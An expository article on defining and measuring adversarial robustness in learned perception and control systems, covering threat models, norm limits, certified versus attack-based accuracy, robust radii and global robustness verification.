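# Defining and measuring adversarial robustness in learned perception and control systems

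## What adversarial robustness means and why it is hard to measure

A learned component is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right output, or at least the same output, when an adversary alters its input within stated limits. A learned component is part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Adversarial robustness is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on such functions and defences against them. It matters most where someone gains from a wrong output, as in malware detection or identity checks, and where a wrong output can injure people, as in driving.

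Mathematically, the component is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. An object detector also takes a picture, but returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A controller takes sensor readings, such as speed and the distance to the car ahead, and returns an action, such as a braking force.

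What counts as a wrong output depends on the system. For a classifier, it is any label other than the true one. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or mislabel one. A controller often has no single right action, so the requirement is usually that its action stays close to what it would have been on the unaltered input, or within a safe range.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model's output changes or becomes wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two studies from 2004, both of which showed that linear spam filters have such inputs. These filters add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. In 2013 two groups independently found a method that also works on neural networks. It treats the alteration as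 an optimisation problem and solves it using the model's gradients.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first appeared in 2013). The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to evade a linear detector with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

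Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choosing, and found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of their altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, and people could hardly see it.

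These networks had good test scores. One small digit classifier made no errors on its training images and erred on only 1.64% of the test images, yet changes averaging 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Both results can hold because test accuracy is measured on inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, and adversarial examples almost never appear in such a sample. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs, like the rational numbers, may have extremely low probability and still lie close to virtually every test case. They presented this as a possible explanation and admitted that they did not know how common such inputs are.

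*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that even classifiers with excellent test results are not learning the concepts that really determine the label. The paper also points out that linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so depth alone cannot be the cause. Theorists are still working on the causes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that most convolutional networks, a standard design for image models, are vulnerable to small adversarial changes in their input.

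### What the adversary may do

A claim of robustness must limit what the adversary may do. Without limits, an adversary could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and any useful classifier would correctly change its output. The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that the adversary may use. The threat model consists of the perturbation set and the adversary's knowledge and capabilities.

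For images, researchers usually define the perturbation set by the size of the change. Write δ for the list of differences between the altered input and the original. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one coordinate: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|
- the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The symbol ε (epsilon) is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in the stated norm. A robustness figure that omits the norm or ε has no definite meaning.

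A common choice is an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255. A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so this limit lets each number move by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can only become 0 to 11 because it cannot go below zero. Each number therefore has up to 17 possible values. The small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers each, so one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, allowed versions, too many for any computer to try.

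Under an ℓ2 limit of ε = 0.5, the adversary can change one number in the same picture by 127 steps, or every number by about 2.3 steps. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception. Both are useful because two laboratories can apply the same limit and compare results. Other kinds of input need other sets of allowed changes. For the PDF detectors, the adversary could add up to a set number of keywords but remove none. For text, the adversary can often replace words with synonyms.

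Robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most query it, and grey-box in between. Keeping a system's internals secret protects it less than one might hope. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker no access to the PDF detector's internals, only 100 sample files and the detector's classifications of them. The attacker trained a substitute on these, attacked the substitute, and evaded the real detector nearly as often as with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues found something similar with images of digits. They altered images to fool one network, enlarged the alterations somewhat, and tested the results on a second network trained on entirely different images. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% when the alterations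 were random noise of the same size.

For these reasons, most robustness tests assume that the attacker knows the model fully. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, makes this assumption and defines the threat model only by the set of allowed perturbations. Attacks on the training data, known as poisoning, are a separate subject, because here the model is already trained and only its input changes.

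### The worst case, random noise and ordinary change

Robustness in this sense depends on the most damaging perturbation in the set, however unusual it is. Testing with random noise measures something else, and Szegedy and colleagues found that the results can differ greatly. One of their small networks misread 2% of unaltered test digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error rate to 2.2%, while alterations of about the same size, computed for that network, raised it to 100%. In another demonstration, accuracy was still 51% under random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits.

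A linear model shows why an adversarial perturbation can shift a score much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An adversary with ε = 8/255 moves every number by that amount in the direction that lowers the score. The effects are tiny individually, but they add up to a shift of about 0.96. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of 3,072, roughly 55, and it grows with the size of the image. Zhao gives the general result that under an ℓ∞ limit, the worst shift of a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Real networks are not linear, so this explains the mechanism but does not predict their error rates.

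Distribution shift means that the inputs in use come from a different source than the training data, as with fog, a new camera, or another country's road signs. Nobody chooses these changes to cause an error, so the natural measure is an average. *RobustBench*, for example, scores models on corrupted images by their accuracy averaged over types and severities of corruption. Some of these changes also fall far outside any small norm limit, since fog alters almost every pixel by a lot. A good result on a distribution shift test is therefore weak evidence of adversarial robustness, and vice versa.

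### Three accuracies and one inequality

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Researchers want to know robust accuracy, but for most models it is unknown. There are too many perturbations to try them all, as the count above shows. Computing the worst case without trying them all is still NP-hard for neural networks, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

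Researchers can bound robust accuracy from above with attacks and from below with certificates. An attack is a search for a perturbation that causes an error. If it finds one, the input is not robust. If it finds none, the input may be robust or the search may have been poor. Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a known error probability, that no allowed perturbation changes the output. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. A missing certificate may mean that the input is not robust or that the proof method was too crude.

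Every input with a valid certificate and the right label is robust, and every robust input survives every attack. Hence

**certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack**

Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, proves that a model classifies 40 of 100 test images correctly and robustly. An attack breaks another 35, including any the model already gets wrong, since leaving the input unchanged is allowed. The remaining 25 are undecided because both the proof and the attack failed. Certified accuracy is therefore 40% and accuracy under attack is 65%. Robust accuracy lies between 40%, if none of the undecided images are robust, and 65%, if all of them are. A stronger attack can only move images from undecided to broken, and a tighter proof method can only move them from undecided to proved. The 40% and 65% bounds hold only if the proofs are valid and both figures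 refer to the same model, images and threat model.

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, while a weak proof method makes it look less robust. In 2013, for example, Biggio and colleagues found that their basic attack mostly failed against neural networks, which seemed much more robust than the other detectors. The attack failed because the networks' output was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction. It worked once the researchers added a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless files. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes the general point that the evidence for a defence without a formal guarantee comes from attacks and is only as strong as those attacks.

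The width of the undecided region depends heavily on how the model was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two CIFAR-10 models of the same architecture at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The first, trained so that a verifier could handle it, reached 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, so its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The second, trained only against attacks, kept 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the paper reports its certified accuracy as about zero. Its robust accuracy could therefore be well above or well below the first model's. The range can be just as wide for text models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*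 (2026) reports on an ordinarily trained Mamba, a type of sequence model, whose robust accuracy under synonym replacement is known only to lie between 0% and about 50%.

The same bracketing works for detectors and controllers, given a yes-or-no criterion such as "finds the pedestrian" or "brakes with at least this force", but the difficulty of each side of the bracket changes. NIST notes that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes at different scales.

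### Robust components and safe systems

All of these figures describe one function, which can be robust while the system around it is unsafe, or the reverse. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian in one altered video frame, the miss may have no effect when the planning software combines many frames with a radar signal. Conversely, even if the detector has a valid certificate at 8/255 for every picture, the certificate doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by far more than eight steps.

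Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes to an input within a norm bound. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, in which people wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. NIST also stresses that an attack's impact can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as on the model.

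Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) also object in *Position* that certified accuracy relies on a test set whose true labels are known. In use there are no labels, so a certificate for a new input establishes only that the prediction is constant in a region around it. The prediction may be wrong throughout that region, and the input may even be an adversarial example that has its own certificate. Their extreme case is a useless classifier that gives the same answer to every input and receives a certificate each time. In practice, several of the text models in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* collapsed into constant or nearly constant classifiers during training, and their certified accuracy stayed at or near their clean accuracy, around 52% in several cases. A reader who looked only at the small gap between the two figures would have thought these models were very robust.

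A controller's robustness also depends on how errors develop over time, because each action changes the next sensor readings. A small error in one braking command may shrink or grow over the following second, and a bound on that single command does not determine which.

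## Local robustness as a property of one input

Robust accuracy adds up yes-or-no answers, one for each test input. Apart from whether the label is right, each answer depends on whether the model is locally robust at that input. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a given norm and limit ε, if

**f(x′) = f(x) for every valid input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε**

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines the property this way, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses the same condition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a network cannot learn such a property from data alone, because "for every" also covers inputs outside the data set.

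For continuous outputs, such as a controller's, the condition allows the output to change by a limited amount: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. Here δ is the largest tolerable change in the output, not the perturbation. For a braking controller, the requirement might be that an error of up to 0.5 metres per second in the speed reading changes the braking force by at most 200 newtons, a limit that has to be set by someone who knows the car.

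Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, has a standard form for such claims: a system, operating in some environment, satisfies a specification. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the model as the system, the adversary as the environment and robustness as the specification. In their definition, the model fails at x if there is an input x* that meets three constraints:

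- Admissibility: x* belongs to a set of allowed inputs, such as images whose values all lie between 0 and 1.
- Distance: a chosen measure of the difference between x and x* stays within a limit α.
- Target behaviour: the model's output changes in the way the adversary wants, by at least β.

The model is locally robust at x if no such x* exists. One can replace any of the constraints and keep the others, for example by requiring a particular wrong label or by measuring distance as change in brightness. The definition also covers the two optimisation problems behind most attacks. One is to fix the target behaviour and find the smallest α, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The other is to fix α and find the largest β, usually the highest value of the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Dreossi and colleagues note that the definition is local because it concerns one input. Global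 conditions, which apply to the whole input domain, need a separate definition.

### The robust radius

A classifier that is locally robust at x for some ε is also robust there for every smaller ε. One number, the robust radius, therefore captures all the yes-or-no answers for that input and norm:

**r(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not locally robust at x for ε }**

This is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different output. The formula uses an infimum (greatest lower bound) instead of a minimum because a point exactly on the boundary between two classes may still receive the original label. In that case, there are differently labelled points arbitrarily close to the boundary but none at the exact distance.

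An attack that changes the label at distance d proves that r(x) ≤ d, and a certificate for ε proves that r(x) ≥ ε. These bounds hold at each input, so robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

For a very small network, one can work out the radius by hand. Take two inputs and two hidden units:

**m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)**

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network assigns class A if m is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5), m = ReLU(1.5) − ReLU(0.5) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the class is A.

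Finding the radius requires knowing where the class is A. If x₂ is zero or negative, x₁ + x₂ is at most x₁ − x₂, so m cannot be positive and the class is B. If x₂ is positive, m is positive exactly when x₁ + x₂ is positive. Class A therefore consists of the points where both x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are positive.

From (1, 0.5), an adversary can leave this region by lowering either x₂ or x₁ + x₂ to zero. Lowering x₂ to zero takes a change of 0.5. Lowering x₁ + x₂ from 1.5 to zero takes a change of at least 0.75 in the ℓ∞ norm, with both coordinates falling by that amount. The smaller change ends at (1, 0), where m = 1 − 1 = 0 and the class is B. No change below 0.5 works, so the ℓ∞ robust radius is exactly 0.5. This is half the value of m at (1, 0.5) because m falls by 2 for every unit that x₂ falls with x₁ fixed.

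The same network has different radii at other inputs. At (1, 0.1) the radius is 0.1, and at (1, 2) it is 1.5, because the route through the sum is shorter there. A network's radius is therefore defined only for a given input.

### Which label should the altered input receive?

The definition so far compares the model's new output with its old one and never mentions the truth. Other papers compare the new output with a true label, and there are two candidates: that of the original input and that of the altered one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by this choice. Write c(x) for the true label of x. An altered input x′ within the limit is then an adversarial example

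- under the prediction-change definition, if f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- under the corrupted-instance definition, if f(x′) ≠ c(x);
- under the error-region definition, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The definitions can give different results even in a small example. Suppose that an email is phishing exactly when it contains both a link and a request for a password, and that a filter has learned to flag every email with a link. The adversary may add or remove one of these two features.

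| Original email | Change | Filter's label | True label | Adversarial example under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| link and request | remove the request | phishing → phishing | phishing → harmless | error region only |
| link and request | remove the link | phishing → harmless | phishing → harmless | prediction change and corrupted instance |
| link only | remove the link | phishing → harmless | harmless → harmless | prediction change only |
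| link only | add a request | phishing → phishing | harmless → phishing | corrupted instance only |

In the second row, the filter is right both times, but the result still counts as a failure under two of the definitions. In the third row, the perturbation corrects a mistake. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ask whether the misclassified original in such a case might be an adversarial example for its correctly classified neighbour. Their own definition excludes this case by requiring that the model classify the original correctly.

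All three definitions agree if the model is right about the original input and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree with each other under the second assumption alone. Both assumptions are often reasonable for correctly classified photographs and very small perturbations.

Without them, the prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" when every bit in a chosen set is 1, applied to random strings of bits, and calculated how many bits an adversary must flip on average. Suppose the learned rule checks 20 bits and the true rule checks only 2 of them. Changing the learned rule's answer takes about 10 flips, since about half of its 20 bits are 0 and all of them must become 1. Producing an error takes at most 3 flips on average by their general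 bound, and usually fewer, because the adversary only has to set the true rule's two bits to 1. The true answer is then "yes", while the learned rule usually still answers "no". The prediction-change definition therefore makes this rule look very robust, although errors lie close to almost every input. If the learned rule is instead identical to a true rule with 20 bits, no perturbation can cause an error, so robustness is infinite under the error-region definition but still about 10 under the prediction-change definition.

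Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. However, it requires the true label of every altered input, and a test set contains labels only for the originals. Most robustness figures, including robust accuracy as defined earlier, therefore rely on the original's true label and on the assumption that the perturbation does not change it, which only tests with people can check.

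The choice of definition also affects the radius of a misclassified input. If the true label at (1, 0.5) in the small network were B, the prediction-change radius would still be 0.5, but the corrupted-instance radius would be zero because the network already misclassifies the unaltered input. A paper that reports an average radius should state whether it includes such inputs and how it counts them.

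### Four properties and the relations between them

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and then picks the highest. A robustness property can therefore require the scores to be stable, or only the final choice. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four properties that researchers train for or try to prove. In the table, f(x) is the list of scores, y is the true label of x, and each condition must hold for every x′ within ε of x.

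| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ |
| Classification robustness | the highest score in f(x′) is that of y |
| Strong classification robustness | the score of y in f(x′) is at least η |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because the input moves by at most ε and the output by at most L times as much. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to change by δ even under a tiny perturbation, and for any fixed L, this violates the Lipschitz bound when the perturbation is smaller than δ/L.

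Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, since no other class can then reach the score of y. With a lower η, the implication can fail because the true class could have a probability of 0.45 and another class 0.5. The converse is also false, because among ten classes the true one can have the highest probability at only 0.3.

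The score-based properties do not imply the label-based ones, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues show this with a digit that the network classifies as a 7 with a probability of 51%. If a perturbation reduces this to 49% and the label becomes 9, the label has changed although the scores have hardly moved. If a perturbation raises it to 91%, the label stays the same but the scores have changed a great deal. The two kinds of property agree when the network is confident. A fall from 85% to 83% violates neither, and a fall from 85% to 45% that turns the 7 into a 9 violates both.

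One of the implications does hold when the margin is large enough. If no score can change by more than δ and the true class leads by more than 2δ at x, then it still leads at every x′. Its own score falls by at most δ, and any other class's score rises by at most δ. Lipschitz certificates use the same reasoning.

Casadio and colleagues then tested the effect of training for one property and verifying another. They trained small networks, with one hidden layer of 30 units, on images of clothing and of German traffic signs, with ten classes in each set. They used the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.1. For 200 test images from each set, they used the verifier Marabou to find the share around which each property held.

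| Trained for | Clothing: standard | Clothing: classification | Signs: standard | Signs: classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Strong classification robustness | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Standard robustness | 65.8% | 2.0% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 100.0% | 34.0% | 97.0% | 4.5% |

The networks trained for Lipschitz robustness did best in every column, and Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps with proving a weaker one. Their parameters probably explain part of this. They set δ = 10 and L = 10, and with ε = 0.1 the Lipschitz condition limits the change in output to 0.1 × 10 = 1. This is ten times stricter than the limit of δ = 10 used in standard training and checked by the verifier. Separating the effect of the stricter limit from that of the Lipschitz condition would require also training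 a network for standard robustness with δ = 1. No network, including those trained for it, satisfied the Lipschitz condition around any of the images.

The gap between 100% and 34% on the clothing pictures shows that a bound on the scores may imply little about labels. Scores in these networks could range from −100 to 100, so a change of 10 can often let another class score higher than the correct one.

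Training for strong classification robustness had almost no effect, even on the weaker property that this robustness is supposed to imply. The implication assumes that a network outputs probabilities, but these networks output clipped scores because Marabou could not handle the usual final step that turns scores into probabilities. This may be part of the reason the training had so little effect, since a score of 0.52 does not guarantee that a class ranks first when scores can run to 100.

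Casadio and colleagues advise against both label-based properties where possible. Suppose a picture of a 7 and a picture of a 9 are less than 2ε apart. Some image then lies within ε of both, and classification robustness requires the model to label it both 7 and 9. Standard robustness avoids this contradiction because it requires only that the scores change gradually. They concede, however, that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret. It has no second parameter, while a Lipschitz limit requires someone to choose how much the probabilities may change per unit of change in the pixels. If only the label has consequences, as when a filter either blocks a file or lets it through, a bound on the scores is useful mainly for keeping the label fixed.

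### What one accuracy at one ε leaves out

Robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose robust radius is larger than ε. It reflects only whether each radius exceeds ε, so with ε = 8/255, a radius of 7.9/255 counts the same as zero, and 8.1/255 counts the same as 80/255.

Bastani and colleagues proposed measuring robustness with two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a radius of at most ε, and adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs, so a smaller severity value is worse. Suppose two models each fail on 20 of 100 images at ε = 8/255, but every failing image has a radius of 7/255 in the first model and 1/255 in the second. Their adversarial frequencies are equal, but an adversary limited to 2/255 can cause no errors in the first model and 20 in the second.

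Severity leaves out the inputs at which a model is robust up to ε. Bastani and colleagues argue that the degree of robustness at those inputs does not matter. Bosman, Berger and colleagues disagree in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, because one network may tolerate only slightly more than ε on most inputs and another much more, and a user would want to know. They add that people often have to choose ε before they know what level is acceptable. Bastani and colleagues have the better case where the application fixes ε, but the usual values for image benchmarks are conventions.

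The alternative is to report robust accuracy as a function of ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed this and called the graph a robustness curve. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε grows. The area under it equals the average robust radius, if misclassified inputs are assigned a radius of zero.

Two such curves can cross, in which case which model looks better depends on the choice of ε. Bosman and colleagues used a verifier to estimate radii for 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. Because these figures come from proofs, the reversal isn't an artefact of a weak attack. Each network was tested on at most 100 images, so the gap at 0.012 amounts to about seven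 images.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which inputs are fragile. The rank correlation between those two networks' radii across images was only 0.18, so an image that was easy to attack in one network was often fairly safe in the other.

Much larger models also change rank. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten values of ε. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of them moved by at least five places over that range. Some of this movement was among defences that were nearly tied. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, three defences scored between 70.3% and 71.1% on 1,000 images, where sampling error alone is about 1.4 points. Rank also depended on the norm, as the defence with the best overall curve in the ℓ∞ norm came 16th in the ℓ2 norm. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*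 (2020) had already warned that the choice of ε and the choice of norm can both heavily bias a comparison.

A curve is still an estimate and has the same one-sided errors as a single accuracy figure. Scionis and colleagues also computed curves from attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and such curves can only err on the high side. Bosman and colleagues used a verifier instead, which gives curves that err on the low side. For most images in the small digit networks, the verifier's lower bound on the radius was within 0.002 of the distance to a known adversarial example. For their CIFAR-10 and traffic sign networks, complete verification required too much computation to produce dependable curves.

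## Global robustness over the whole input domain

A certificate at a test image covers the perturbation set around that image, but a model in use receives other images. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one perturbation set fills at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the volume of the input domain, so certificates for all 10,000 test images would cover at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of it. Most of the remaining volume is meaningless noise, but the certificates rarely cover new photographs either, because two different photographs almost always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values.

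A random test sample supports a statistical conclusion. If 40% of the test images are robust, then 40% of future images from the same source are too, within sampling error. This estimate can fail if the source changes, and it doesn't establish whether any particular new image is robust. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) points out that checking more neighbourhoods doesn't solve this, because each check takes time and a finite number cannot practically cover such a large domain. Global robustness is instead a condition on every possible input.

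### Why the obvious condition fails

The obvious way to extend local robustness is to require it everywhere:

**for all inputs x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′)**

Only a constant classifier meets this condition. To see why, suppose that f meets it, and take any two inputs a and b from a domain that contains the straight line between them, as the set of all images does. Divide the line into N equal steps, with N at least ‖b − a‖/ε:

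pₖ = a + (k/N)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, N

Neighbouring points are ‖b − a‖/N apart, which is at most ε, so they have the same label. Hence f(a) = f(p₀) = f(p₁) = … = f(p_N) = f(b). Since a and b were arbitrary, f gives every input the same label.

At ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other, such as a dog into a cat. This remains true when pixel values are rounded to 256 levels, since each step can move every value by up to eight levels. The result also holds on connected domains where the straight line between two inputs may leave the domain. The inputs reachable from a given input by a chain of small steps form a set that is both open and closed in the domain, and the only non-empty set of this kind in a connected domain is the whole domain.

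*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of global robustness. The main proposals add an output, exempt some inputs, use scores instead of labels, or restrict the domain.

### Abstaining between classes

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output ⊥ for when the classifier abstains. They require that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different class labels, although one or both may receive ⊥. Any chain of inputs that leads from one labeled dog to one labeled cat in steps no larger than ε must therefore include an input on which the classifier abstains.

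They build such a classifier from an ordinary one. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, and let Kᵢ be an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, which they compute layer by layer. If class j has the highest score, the new network also computes

**y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε)**

and abstains unless yⱼ is larger than y⊥. A perturbation of size ε can change each yᵢ by at most Kᵢε, so if yⱼ exceeds y⊥, no other class can overtake it and the original classifier is locally robust at that input.

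Applying this rule with ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε. The midpoint of two inputs at most ε apart is within ε/2 of both. If the two inputs received different labels, the original classifier would have to give the midpoint both labels, which is impossible.

The small network from the discussion of the robust radius, m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), illustrates the rule. Its output changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ change in the input. For ε = 0.1, the network can output A if m > 0.1, output B if m < −0.1, and abstain otherwise. Inputs labelled A and B then differ by more than 0.2 in m, but inputs within 0.1 of each other differ by at most 0.2, so the condition holds. Along the line x₁ = 1, m equals 2x₂ near the boundary, so the network abstains for x₂ from −0.05 to 0.05. This band is 0.1 wide, and a narrower one would put some inputs labelled A within ε of inputs labelled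 B.

Elsewhere the rule abstains unnecessarily. At (−5, 0) both ReLUs output zero, so m = 0 and the network abstains, even though the nearest input of class A is 2.5 away.

Under this guarantee, an adversary can still make the network abstain. At (1, 0.06) the network answers A, and lowering x₂ by 0.01 makes it abstain. A malware filter can send such cases to an analyst, but a braking controller needs a safe fallback. An adversary can also turn an abstention into a wrong answer. At (1, 0.04), m is 0.08 and the network abstains. If the true class is A, lowering x₂ by 0.1 gives m = −0.12 and the wrong answer B. The condition therefore protects an input only if the network would have answered correctly without the perturbation.

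A classifier that always abstains trivially meets the condition, so a claim of global robustness needs an accompanying accuracy figure. Leino and colleagues discourage abstention by treating the abstention output ⊥ as an extra class during training that is never correct. On handwritten digits, they report 63% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 1.58.

This guarantee requires valid Lipschitz bounds. If a program wrongly took the constant of the small network to be 1, it would abstain only up to |m| = 0.05. It would then label (1, 0.03) as A and (1, −0.03) as B, although they are only 0.06 apart. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier certifiers could sometimes issue false certificates, which an attacker could exploit. One cause is power iteration, a common approximation method that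 does not guarantee a valid upper bound. They wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code is correct.

### Exempting uncertain inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the ordinary classifier and exempt inputs with small margins from the robustness requirement. They call a network δ-globally robust for a class if no allowed perturbation changes the label of any input that the network assigns to that class with a margin of at least δ. The smallest δ for which this holds is the minimal globally robust bound. A smaller bound is better because the guarantee then covers more inputs.

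In the small network, m is the margin of class A if class B always scores zero. At (1, 0.1) the margin is 0.2, and lowering x₂ by 0.1 changes the label to B. A perturbation of size 0.1 cannot lower m by more than 0.2, so every input with a larger margin keeps its label. The minimal globally robust bound for class A is therefore just above 0.2.

This is twice the threshold in the abstention rule, because the condition also forbids a change from label A with high confidence to label B with low confidence. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this condition too strict for some uses. In their example, a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% probability and, after a small change to the picture, "cat" with 60%. If the user rejects all answers below 80%, the only harm is that the second answer is rejected. Their symmetric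 condition therefore forbids a change of label only when the network is confident about both inputs. This is the same as Leino and colleagues' condition for a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is at or below the threshold.

To compute the minimal bound, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the input with the largest margin whose label an adversary can still change. Their verifier, VHAGaR, treats this as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

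1. It writes down the network's computation twice, once for an unknown input x and once for its altered version x′. Each ReLU in each copy has a variable that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if not.
2. It adds constraints that make x′ an allowed perturbation of x, that give x the chosen class with a margin of at least δ, and that give x′ another class.
3. It asks a solver for the largest δ that satisfies all the constraints.

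The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of on-off variables, and the second copy doubles that number. VHAGaR reduces the running time by finding relations between the copies. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies. VHAGaR also gives the solver a good starting value by running an attack that changes both the input and the perturbation.

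The solver can stop at any time and return a range for the bound. Adversarial examples give the lower end and proofs give the upper end. This is the reverse of robust accuracy, because a higher value here means a less robust network.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and stopped the solver after three hours. The average range was 1.9 percentage points wide, compared with 154.7 for a search using Marabou. The table gives results for handwritten digits in the ℓ∞ norm, averaged over pairs of original and target classes. All margins are percentages of the largest margin the network can give to any input.

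| Network | ε | Range for the minimal bound | Largest margin in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, trained against attacks | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| 100 neurons, trained against attacks | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 550 neurons | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
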